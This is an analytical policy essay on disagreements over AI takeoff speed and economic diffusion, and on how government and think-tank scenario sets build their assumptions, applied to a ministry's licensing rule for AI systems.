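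Their opponents say that lower loss does not necessarily lead to general intelligence. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that systems that generate text one piece at a time lack an internal model of how the world works and cannot plan. Others expect a shortage of data. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality, human-written public text between 2026 and 2032, although AI-generated text may partly replace it. Those who think a few new designs would be enough tend to expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, while those who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. A few also doubt that current systems could ever invent the methods that would replace them. If they are right, automating AI research with those systems would not bring about a takeoff.

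People can interpret even the record of past progress in different ways. Models have sometimes seemed to gain an ability suddenly, which encourages people to expect more surprises. But Sarma and colleagues describe research which found that many of these jumps disappear when researchers use a finer measure than right or wrong. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 50% to 90%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 35%, and at 99% per step it reaches 90%. Gradual improvement on the steps can therefore look like a sudden leap to someone who tracks only finished tasks.

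Sarma and colleagues suggest watching the training runs that cost $10 billion or more. The case for present methods becomes stronger if the resulting models can handle unfamiliar problems, and weaker if they remain brittle. But nobody has a dependable test for telling an unfamiliar problem from a disguised version of one in the training data, so a sceptic can always suspect that a model has seen something similar before.

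### How fast capability spreads through the economy

Narayanan compares the adoption of AI to the electrification of factories in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture he gave to AI researchers that July. Factory owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else in place, so they gained little. Narayanan says it took 40 years for people to work out that electric power could go wherever they needed it, and to rearrange factories, training and employment accordingly. He expects AI to pass through similar stages, from better models to useful products, then early use, and finally the reorganisation of work. He thinks this last stage takes decades and has barely begun even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

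Narayanan and Kapoor also expect caution to slow the adoption of AI where mistakes can do serious harm. They give the example of a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. After experiences like this, hospitals and courts often stay with simple, decades-old statistical methods.

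The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users determine the speed of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious ones. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions to adopt a sepsis detector, but without any of these a doctor can ask ChatGPT whether a treatment plan is missing anything. The same program can also help a lawyer, a programmer or a president's adviser, so it can spread without any institution deciding to adopt it.

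The two sides disagree about how many doctors already use AI for clinical decisions. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for this purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI in some way, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Differences in the samples and questions probably explain much of the gap, but each side also chose the figure that fits its idea of adoption. For Narayanan and Kapoor, access to a tool means little until people use it regularly for important work. They were dismayed to learn that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

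The AI Futures Project doubts that hours of use are the right measure. An official could set a country's tariffs in one chatbot session, which would barely add to the hours but would add a good deal to AI's influence. This is a fair point about political decisions but less convincing about economic growth, because firms raise their output by changing how they do most of their work.

Economic statistics don't yet show whether AI will spread slowly or rapidly. Sarma and colleagues report that research in Denmark found very little effect on the labour market through early 2024. That result is consistent with slow diffusion, but also with the early stage of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years on training and reorganisation that produce no measurable output before the gains arrive. Believers in rapid diffusion add that today's figures are weak evidence about future systems that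 could solve the problems of their own installation. This may be true, but then no present evidence could count against their view.

The speed of diffusion matters to the licensing rule only for some dangers. Slow diffusion would give the ministry years to react to mass unemployment, but slow diffusion elsewhere gives it no extra time to react to what an AI company might do with a powerful system it has not released.

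### Whether AI research by AI accelerates itself

People on all sides use words like "gradual" and "slow" to mean different things. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which most economists would call explosive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence that lasts decades or centuries. Two advisers could therefore both tell the ministry to expect a slow takeoff and disagree about nearly everything that followed.

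Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to play a gradually larger part in AI research, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but in its model, continuous progress becomes extremely fast. They disagree about whether anything will limit the speed of progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest several possible limits on the speed of AI progress. One is the research community. The number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, but they cite a study of 241 academic subjects which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades before these became the basis of the field. Another limit is the need to learn from the world. The program AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving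 cars took more than twenty years to develop because engineers had to prove each improvement on real roads before they could safely attempt the next. Drug trials are slower still, and researchers can't make a patient's body respond sooner by thinking more.

The AI Futures Project answers the example of the car by pointing out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. If people can learn from so little experience, no law prevents machines from doing the same, and later systems may learn from even less. This is a good reply to claims of a fixed limit, but it doesn't show that AI will reach the teenager's efficiency soon, and a teenager also brings sixteen years of experience with moving objects to the first lesson. The argument doesn't help with drug trials either, but it may not need to, because most AI research takes place on computers and doesn't have to wait for patients.

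Narayanan warns that "self-improvement" can mean two different things. A company could claim it because its AI had tried thousands of small changes to a program and kept those that worked, which engineers have automated for years. It could also mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. He expects the first kind to raise speed and efficiency, which are easy to check, and to do much less for creativity, which nobody knows how to test. He and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems start to improve themselves.

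### A growth model with one disputed number

A simple model, which economists use for research in general, shows how much depends on the third dispute. Let A be the level of AI software, so that doubling A lets developers reach the same capability with half the computing power for training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that by one measure A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is nine or ten doublings. Let R be the amount of research effort. The software then improves at the rate

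dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · R^λ,

where c sets the overall pace. The number λ expresses how much extra effort helps. With λ = 0.6, twice the effort produces about 1.5 times the progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in each other's way. The number β expresses how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β = 0.4 and constant effort, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 24%. With β = 0.8, it lowers it by 43%.

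Now suppose AI does the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to

A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of the software now has two effects. It supplies more research effort, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, and it uses up the easier ideas. On net, growth speeds up by 15% with each doubling if β is 0.4 and slows down by 13% if β is 0.8. In each case in the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

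| β | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.6 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 42 months | 20.2 years |

Progress starts at one doubling a year, so a takeoff that brings ten years' progress in one means ten doublings within a year. In the model, such a year begins about 6.4 years after the start if β is 0.4, but never occurs if β is 0.8. An adviser who thinks ideas get harder to find at the slower rate should therefore call takeoff plausible, and one who thinks the rate is faster should not, even if they agree about everything else in the equation.

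If β is 0.4, the software in the model also becomes infinitely good after 7.7 years. This can't happen, so something missing from the equation must eventually matter. The most obvious omission is computing power. AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, and better software doesn't manufacture chips. Suppose a shortage of chips makes effective research effort grow only with the square root of A. Growth then slows down even when β is 0.4, and ten doublings take about 14 years.

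Cunningham and colleagues build richer models that include chips, data and the parts of research that still require people. To determine whether acceleration sustains itself, they add up the strength of every path by which better software leads to further improvement. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in A, with outside inputs such as human labour held fixed, raises the speed of improvement by more than 1%. In the simple model above, this means λ is larger than β. Some of the factors that the simple model omits can also speed up growth. If better AI earns more money, for example, companies can buy more chips and collect more data, which strengthens the loop.

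The starting pace also matters. If the first doubling took three months instead of twelve, ten doublings would take only about five years, even with β at 0.8. Progress would be slowing throughout, but officials might find it hard to distinguish from a takeoff while it was happening.

Finally, the model describes software, but the ministry cares about what the software does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad capabilities that most jobs require. If only the narrow capabilities accelerated, that would confirm part of *AI 2027*, but the economy would still look much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

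### How each side reads the evidence of 2026

Believers in takeoff cite METR's horizons more readily than any other measurement. By May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The AI Futures Project treats performance on long research and programming tasks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts, and Narayanan asks what happens in the other half. A system that succeeds on 70% of tasks might get the same 70% right every time, and then a firm could safely hand those tasks over, or it might fail unpredictably on any task. His team found that accuracy rose dramatically in models released over about 24 months, while reliability, which includes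 consistency and recognising one's own errors, rose by only five to ten percentage points.

These findings are compatible, because unreliability may slow AI research less than it slows adoption elsewhere. An unreliable agent is a liability for a bank, but a laboratory can often run the same experiment ten times and keep the best result. The reliability figures are therefore better evidence for Narayanan's view of the economy than for his view of self-improvement.

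The data on adoption by firms are just as ambiguous. The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. If the share keeps rising by six percentage points a year, half of firms will use AI in a little under five years. If it keeps growing by the same proportion, half will use it in under three. Two data points can't show which projection is right, so people will tend to choose the one that fits their theory. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that a firm can answer "yes" to the Census question without having reorganised anything.

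Evidence about AI research itself comes mostly from the companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic stated that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The AI Futures Project would probably see this as a sign that its loop is beginning to close. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work led by AI doesn't measure the rate of progress. Sarma and colleagues warn that as ideas become harder to find, more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace. In the model, R could be rising quickly while growth stayed the same.

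Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the loop. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, and calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is that each point has added about 9% since programming agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor can cite this as evidence that the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration. The AI Futures Project can cite the paper's finding that the figure has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

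Neither side should put much weight on the gap between 9% and 15%. Cunningham and colleagues call the uncertainty vast, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then and probably now speed up many tasks, but the trial is still a reason to distrust estimates that rely on what engineers report. Historical studies don't settle the question either. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, researchers have found that progress becomes harder as technology advances, which means β is above zero. Both camps can accept that, but they need to know whether β is larger than λ when machines do the research.

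More years of ordinary observation may not show which theory is right. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both groups spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. Kapoor and colleagues all expect that most existing tests of AI may soon be too easy for it, that AI systems may still fail at simple errands in 2029, and that strong AGI will probably not have arrived by then. High test scores and failures at simple errands are therefore consistent with both theories. The technology publisher O'Reilly suggests signs that would better distinguish them, such as a breakthrough in robotics or success in fields far from programming. Yet a sudden acceleration inside a laboratory could come before either.

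The most useful data are the companies' internal records of how much research their systems do and how much they speed it up. Both groups want governments to watch for a secret acceleration and want information about capabilities to reach people outside the companies quickly. The ministry could add a reporting duty to its licensing rule without first deciding which theory is right, and the reports would help it estimate how strong the feedback loop is.

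## Where theory enters when a set of scenarios is built

A ministry that uses a published scenario set also relies on the beliefs of the people who built it. The builders may write some of these beliefs down as assumptions. Others enter when the builders decide which factors to vary, how far each can move, and which combinations to discard. The British set is a good place to look for such beliefs because the Government Office for Science has described how it built two editions, the first developed in 2023 and replaced by the second in June 2026.

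### Choosing the factors

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) lists 27 uncertainties drawn from desk research and expert workshops. The office grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It used developments it considered more certain as the background to all five scenarios. One was that the most advanced models would keep improving for the next few years, because larger models trained on more data had generally been better. Someone who expected this pattern to break down soon would have counted continued improvement among the uncertainties.

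Grouping the uncertainties also meant deciding which things go together. The 2023 axis for use ran from a future where AI was less common and the public felt negative about it to one where AI was part of daily life and the public felt positive. A future in which people use AI all day and resent it fits neither end. The office called its two-ended axes an "unrealistically binary simplification" and put detail back when it wrote the stories, but by then it had chosen which combinations to write about.

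After peer reviewers commented on the first set of scenarios, the 2026 edition split the single factor for adoption and job losses into two. This made room for a new scenario, "Augmented Growth", which scores 4 out of 5 for adoption but only 2 for labour displacement. People who think AI mainly replaces workers and people who think it mainly makes them more productive can now express their disagreement as a difference between scenarios.

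The office also moved shortages of computing power and data from the access factor to the capability factor, because it saw a "more direct correlation" with capability. That is reasonable if shortages mainly limit how good AI becomes, but an adviser who thinks they mainly determine who can afford AI would have kept them under access.

### How far each factor can move

The ends of an axis determine which futures the set can contain. In 2026 the office scored each factor from 1 to 5, treating the two ends as plausible outcomes for 2030 and leaving out more extreme ones. Even a capability score of 1 means AI far better than 2026's systems. In "Slow Burn", the gentlest of the five worlds, AI writes nearly all computer code by 2030, and progress slows only after 2028. The set therefore doesn't include a future in which AI stops improving in 2027.

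The office's reason is that companies would find new ways to use existing models even if research slowed. This is a good reason to expect AI to become more useful, but a weaker reason to expect the models themselves to improve. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead counts stalled progress as one of four plausible classes of scenario.

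The difference matters to a ministry considering a large public computing centre. If progress stalls, the centre might stand half empty, or it might be cheap to run and good enough for years. None of the scenarios in the British set would let officials find out which.

### The arithmetic of incoherence

Five factors with two extremes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. For the first edition, the office compared each extreme with every extreme of the other factors, 40 pairs in all, and eliminated combinations that seemed "particularly implausible or incoherent", which left 13. The office's account of its method gives these totals but doesn't list the rejected pairs, so the rules below are invented.

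Suppose the first rule is that high capability cannot occur with low adoption. This rule fixes two factors and leaves three free, so it removes 2³ = 8 combinations and 24 remain. The second rule is that open access to the best models cannot occur with high safety. It also covers eight combinations, but the first rule has already removed two of them, so 18 remain.

If the ministry withdraws the first rule, the set grows to 24 combinations. The six restored combinations all pair high capability with low adoption, which is the future that believers in slow diffusion expect if AI keeps improving. Whether the set includes their view therefore depends on a single claim about how quickly people adopt good technology.

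Two more rules leave 13 futures, which happens to match the office's number. One rule excludes futures that combine high capability with high safety, and the other excludes those that combine open access with poor global cooperation. The four rules, each a belief that fits in one sentence, have removed 19 of the 32 futures. Dropping the first rule now would restore only three futures, because the other rules also exclude the rest of those it removed. A critic therefore needs the full list of rules to work out the effect of any one of them.

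The office's glossary says that axes should be independent of each other. This makes more sense as advice to choose factors that measure different things than as a requirement that no factor influence any other. Under that requirement, no combination could be incoherent and all 32 would survive. Even after choosing distinct factors, the office needs theories about how they affect one another to decide which combinations to eliminate.

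### Capability and adoption in the British set

The scores in the two editions show which combinations were included in the final sets. The 2023 edition has "safety" and "use" where the table has "security" and "adoption".

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 edition** | | | |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 3 |
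| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| **2026 edition** | | | |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 4 |

In 2023 the office allowed high capability to occur with low adoption, since "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scores 5 for capability and 2 for adoption. In 2026 it merged that scenario with "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", because the two overlapped, and called the result "Take-Off", which scores 4 for adoption. The office redefined the scales between editions, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but within the 2026 set every scenario with a capability score of at least 3 has an adoption score of at least 4.

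The Government Office for Science says its scenarios generally assume that higher capability leads to higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. In the high-adoption scenarios, it also assumes that AI becomes much cheaper than a person doing the same job, so firms that hesitate to adopt it lose business to competitors. It concedes that adoption could lag behind capability if access is tightly restricted or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist. Fewer people might then lose their jobs, even with very capable AI.

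The office's historical comparisons reflect the same belief. In Slow Burn, where AI is relatively weak, it spreads about as quickly as electricity did in the early twentieth century. In Open Frontier it spreads like the internet, and in Augmented Growth like smartphones. In the other two scenarios it spreads faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan also compares AI to electricity, but he expects slow adoption even if the technology is excellent.

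This limits what officials can learn from testing a policy against the scenarios. Suppose they test an emergency income scheme for people who lose their jobs to AI, and find that it is vital in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They cannot tell whether strong AI or rapid adoption made it vital, because no scenario in the set has one without the other. Similarly, the only 2026 scenario with the highest capability has the lowest security. Officials who want to know how the licensing rule would work in a takeoff that people still control would have to write that scenario themselves.

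Departments can narrow the set further. Britain's health department adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning and treated high capability as a baseline, because it thought the real question was how the health system would use advanced AI. It chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which all score 4 or 5 for adoption. The department consulted clinicians and regulators, and it kept the depth of adoption as an uncertainty to examine. But it left out the two scenarios with the lowest adoption, even though some of the best evidence for slow diffusion comes from hospitals.

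### Scoring the influences

Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, makes beliefs like these easier to inspect. Analysts score how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders every outcome of the other factors, instead of declaring that two outcomes cannot occur together. The scores usually run from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).

The invented example below uses three factors, each either high or low. The scenario tested has high capability, low security and low adoption. Each row shows how one of these outcomes affects the chance that the other factors are high. The effect on the low outcome is the same number with the opposite sign.

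| Outcome in the scenario | Effect on high capability | Effect on high security | Effect on high adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| High capability | – | −2 | +2 |
| Low security | 0 | – | −1 |
| Low adoption | 0 | 0 | – |

The analyst adds up each column. High adoption scores 2 − 1 = +1, so low adoption scores −1. The scenario contains low adoption even though the other factors favour high adoption, so it is inconsistent. A scenario passes only if its outcome in every column has the highest total or ties for it.

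An adviser who believes in slow diffusion might replace the +2 with 0, because he thinks better AI does little by itself to change how firms work. High adoption then totals −1 and low adoption +1, so low adoption passes. Low security also passes, with a total of +2, and high capability passes with a tie. The scenario is now consistent, and everyone can see that changing one number made it so. If he had entered +1 instead, the two adoption outcomes would tie, and the method would allow either.

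The method also separates the two directions of influence. A colleague could accept the 0 but argue that companies with few customers can't pay for ever-larger training runs. She would then change the effect of low adoption on high capability from 0 to −1, and the scenario would fail again, this time because weak sales hold back research. If someone says only that high capability and low adoption "don't go together", readers can't tell which of these claims they are making, and the evidence for each is quite different.

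The Government Office for Science publishes written notes on how its six factors affect one another, but they often allow for opposite effects. For instance, it says highly capable AI could drive an arms race and fragment the world, "Though it could also mobilise cooperation." Acknowledging both possibilities is honest, but a reader can't tell how much weight each received. With two possible states for each factor, scoring all these effects would take 120 numbers, which a group could produce in a few days.

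The numbers would still depend on the theories of the people who supply them, and a column total can look more exact than the guesses behind it. The method also favours settled worlds, in which every factor fits the others. If powerful AI arrives in 2029 and firms need twenty years to reorganise around it, there will be strong pressure to adopt AI in 2030 but little adoption. An analyst who scores the pressure correctly could reject that world as inconsistent, although the theory of slow diffusion predicts it. To avoid this, the scores must describe what an influence can achieve by the scenario's date.

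### The experts' vote and the absence of British policy

Experts voted, and the office chose five of the 13 remaining combinations as scenarios because it considered them "sufficiently diverse and interesting". Coherence did not determine which of the 1,287 possible sets of five it chose.

Which scenarios experts find interesting depends on what they think matters. An expert who worries about criminals will want a world of freely available models, while one who worries about monopoly will want a world with two dominant companies. An expert who considers both worries exaggerated may want a dull scenario in which AI helps a little and causes few problems, but that scenario is unlikely to be voted the most interesting. Such a vote is a sensible way to find scenarios that stretch officials' thinking, but it doesn't show which futures are more likely.

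The first edition also deliberately excluded largely benign futures. The office had left government action out of the scenarios so that departments could test their own ideas. Most of the experts it consulted expected no benign future without such action, because they thought government would have to act to control the risks. Their conclusion follows if they are right about that need, but someone who expects markets, courts and professional caution to contain most harms would see no reason to exclude a benign future. The 2026 edition added Augmented Growth, partly to balance risks with opportunities.

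The Government Office for Science called its 2023 scenarios plausible, meaning that the experts it spoke to generally felt they could happen. But the scenarios leave out British policy, and the office also wrote that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030, so every scenario contains something the office considers implausible.

This distorts the scenarios more where Britain has more influence. It probably matters little for the speed of research in California, but it could matter a lot for unemployment in Britain, because the government would almost certainly respond to mass layoffs. The separation is also hard to maintain, because in Augmented Growth the allies that agree on international safety standards include the Five Eyes countries, of which Britain is one.

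### Other builders, other axes

The Centre for Future Generations, the European think tank whose five scenarios were used to score policy options, began with 25 factors and kept nine. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster. Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers.

The centre left out job losses and rapid uptake of AI because it considered them "downstream", or largely the result of other factors such as what AI can do. The British office includes adoption as a factor but keeps it closely tied to capability, while the centre doesn't treat it as a core factor. Both approaches make it hard to represent powerful AI that spreads slowly.

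The centre is more open than the office about what it excluded. Under one of its rules, the US and China will not enter an escalating AI race unless AI can greatly speed up AI research, because governments would otherwise be unlikely to make AI such a high security priority. A reader who thinks governments often race out of fear will disagree, and could point to the late 1950s, when many American politicians demanded more missiles to close a gap with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist. Open Frontier, a scenario in the British set, is close to the future the centre rejects, since it combines slow AI progress with cyberwarfare and conflict in East Asia.

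The centre also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It said that such futures were not unlikely, but that misuse mattered more for policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. This is risky in a set that a ministry might use to decide whether to ban such models, because officials would find misuse in every scenario with powerful open models and could easily conclude that openness always causes it.

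Because the centre published its rules, readers can also find mistakes in them. As printed, the rule about open models forbids the cases where safeguards fail, which the centre meant to keep. Under another rule, without an international agreement, no developer can be a year ahead of all its competitors while America's lead over China is under a year. By the centre's definitions, this excludes any future in which a Chinese company is far ahead of everyone else. The centre defines the American lead the other way round in the accompanying explanation, so the mistake is probably a slip in the write-up.

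The four printed rules, applied literally, leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The centre then reached a set of about ten by grouping similar futures and judging which were "must-have". That step required more judgment than applying the rules, and it is harder to check.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five core scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual, and in whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. "Fast" here means driven by automated research, so this axis leaves out rapid progress by human researchers.

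The OECD chose very different axes for four scenarios in 2024: how far the global governance system prioritizes safety and responsibility, and how far it prioritizes inclusion and access. The world achieves both in the ideal scenario, one at the expense of the other in two more, and neither in the worst. The speed of AI progress is not an axis. In these scenarios, governance is the force that shapes the future, whereas the British office left its own government's decisions out of its scenarios.

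The OECD had a good reason for this, because its scenarios structured a meeting that October on the future of global AI governance and the OECD's part in it (OECD, 2024). The OECD (2025) also describes the scenarios its expert group had discussed as a key input to the meeting. Delegates deciding what an international organisation should do need scenarios that vary what such organisations can influence. In 2026, when the OECD wanted to know how far AI might progress, it sorted scenarios by the pace of progress instead.

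Each choice of axes directs attention to a different part of the ministry's licensing rule.

| Scenario set | Main differences between scenarios | What a test of the licensing rule would emphasise |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Six factors, grouped by pace of progress | Whether the rule acts early enough |
| Centre for Future Generations | Pace of progress and concentration of development | Whether there are few enough developers to license, and whether licences would protect the largest |
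| OECD, 2024 | Priority given to safety and to access | Whether the rule buys safety by shutting out poorer countries and smaller firms |

Other policies look more or less necessary for the same reason. A fund to give poorer countries access to computing power seems essential in the OECD's matrix, where two of the four scenarios go wrong for lack of inclusion. In the centre's set, the same fund could look like a way to reduce a dominant company's power or to spread dangerous systems, depending on the scenario. Emergency income support stands out in the British set because job losses have their own axis. The OECD discusses changes in work in all four of its scenarios, so these changes don't distinguish one scenario from another.

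The OECD's matrix also defines the best scenario in advance as the one with both safety and inclusion, so any policy that promotes either seems to be an improvement. The axes give officials no reason to ask whether a well-designed safety rule could fail if AI developed faster than the regulator could hire staff.

### What expert review can correct

The builders of these sets can reply that they did not rely on one person's theory. The British office consulted more than 70 experts for its first edition and sent the second to outside reviewers, including the economists Diane Coyle and Anton Korinek and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The Centre for Future Generations invited 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, and excluded anyone directly affiliated with industry.

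Review of this kind does change scenarios. It led the British office to separate job losses from adoption, which was an improvement. The centre had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict, but after reviewers suggested that rival powers might settle into a long, wary stand-off, it wrote both endings. In each case someone outside the core team noticed that the builders had treated two separate things as one.

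But review corrects errors that differ from person to person much better than errors the reviewers share. Suppose 70 experts estimate how many firms will rely on AI in 2030. Each has a personal error of about 10 percentage points, and all have a further error of 5 points in the same direction because they hold the same theory of adoption. One expert's typical error is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points. The typical error of the group's average is

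√(10²/70 + 5²) ≈ 5.1 points.

Averaging has removed nearly all of the personal error but none of the shared error. With a thousand such experts, the figure would still be 5 points.

AI scenarios also draw on a fairly small group of experts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs both advised on the British set and on the centre's. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) records that Hobbs, then at the OECD, also explained how a survey of 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions would feed into its scenarios. The centre's reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, who wrote the scenarios for the Canadian exercise. When several sets include or omit the same future, a ministry should therefore not count them as separate confirmations, even though some of these experts may disagree sharply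 with one another.

Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor appears among the named advisers to the British or the European set. Others on the lists may share their view, so someone may still have argued for slow diffusion. Builders could make sure that someone does by asking people with opposing theories to write their exclusion rules separately, before they meet. If one group rejects a combination and the other keeps it, the builders could retain it and record the disagreement. For the licensing rule, the ministry could add to the five British scenarios a sixth in which a few companies have AI that outperforms experts while most firms and hospitals still barely use it.

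## Whether provisional assumptions can replace theory

A planner might object that scenarios don't need this theory. She can suppose that AI systems do most AI research by the end of 2028 and work out how the licensing rule would perform, without believing the supposition or any theory that predicts it. Schools likewise hold fire drills without needing to expect a fire that day.

Mathematicians also reason from assumptions they don't assert. To prove that the square of an even number is even, they assume a number is even, write it as 2k, and calculate that its square is 4k², which is also even. They then drop, or "discharge", the assumption and keep only the conditional that if a number is even, so is its square. The planner likewise ends up with a conditional about her rule, which someone can accept even if they expect automated research to be decades away.

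People also act on possibilities they don't believe in. In *Anticipation, Abduction and the Economy of Research*, Chiffi, Proover and Pietarinen describe a hiker who meets a bear and leaves because it could attack, without having to believe that it will. They draw on the philosopher Charles Peirce to argue that people can reasonably act on a hypothesis because they hope it is right. If planners can do the same, the ministry could suppose certain futures instead of arguing about which ones are plausible.

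The comparison with proof has a weakness, however. If the conclusion Q follows from the supposition P together with K, everything else the planner relies on, then "if P, then Q" follows from K alone. She has discharged P but still depends on K. K is undisputed arithmetic in the proof about even numbers, but in the ministry's case it includes claims about how companies, customers and regulators behave. She could move K into the condition too and assert only "if K and P, then Q". That would commit her to nothing, but the ministry couldn't use the result until someone judged K reliable enough.

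### Choosing what to suppose

A ministry could make endless suppositions but has time to examine perhaps ten. The AI Futures Project recommends testing a plan by asking what happens if making AI safe is harder than expected, if the head of an AI company secretly wants to be a dictator, or if China has time to build its own supply of chips. These are sensible questions, but they come from a group that expects a race to build extremely powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption, might ask what happens if hospitals buy systems that fail in practice. Neither side has to believe its suppositions, but its theory affects which ones it thinks of.

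The planner can reply that she chooses suppositions by what is at stake, as defence planners do when they prepare for unlikely wars. This is a good reason to rank an unlikely disaster above a likely inconvenience. But she needs a theory to judge what is at stake. The automation of AI research seems more important than the automation of tax accounting because it might lead to a takeoff. An adviser who doesn't believe it could lead to one will see much less at stake.

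People can also imagine a disaster following from almost any supposition. One adviser supposes that, without licensing, a careless company causes a catastrophe. Another supposes that licensing drives the company's researchers to a country with no safety rules, where they cause one anyway. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls such pairs of arguments weak and preliminary because more careful analysis will make them obsolete. That analysis would have to cover how each disaster could happen, which requires claims about researchers, companies and AI.

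Peirce's approach doesn't avoid the problem either. According to Chiffi and colleagues, the reasoning that produces new hypotheses also involves judging how plausible they are and how fruitful they would be to investigate.

### One supposition and two scenarios

Suppose the ministry provisionally assumes that, by the end of 2028, AI systems will do more than half of the research at the leading AI companies. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any scenario that assumes a longer timeline once that share passes 50%. Suppose also that the authority that inspects systems before their release can handle four a month. This figure and the others in the example are invented.

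If AI spreads rapidly, customers want each new system as soon as it exists, so developers have a strong reason to release their best work. Ten applications arrive each month and inspectors clear four, so after a year 72 systems are waiting, which is 18 months' work. Ministers come under pressure to approve systems faster. Suppose that inspectors miss a dangerous flaw in a licensed system, and that it comes to light a year after release. If 2% of firms used the system at first and the share doubled every three months, 32% now depend on it. The authority can hardly withdraw the licence without disrupting the economy.

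If AI spreads slowly, customers spend years on contracts, legal advice and training. A developer then earns less from releasing its best system and may gain more by keeping it for its own research. Only one application arrives each month, so there is no backlog. A flawed system reaches perhaps 3% of firms within a year, and the authority can withdraw its licence fairly easily. But the inspectors never see the most powerful systems, because the companies don't release them.

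Both scenarios begin with the same supposition and the same law. In the first, the ministry needs more inspectors and a safe way to withdraw a system that many firms rely on. In the second, it needs the power to inspect systems that nobody outside the company uses. A planner who wrote only one of these scenarios would have chosen a theory of diffusion, perhaps without noticing.

She has to supply premises about more than diffusion. The supposition covers the share of research that machines do, but not whether research as a whole becomes faster. If each theory of diffusion could be combined with either a yes or a no to that question, the ministry would have four scenarios.

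Planners' reasoning is also less secure than a mathematician's, because a new premise can overturn a planner's conclusion but never that of a valid proof. For example, planners might conclude that developers will release their best systems to earn money, but that no longer follows if the government has taken over the companies. Planners therefore have to assume, for each conclusion, that nothing like this happens.

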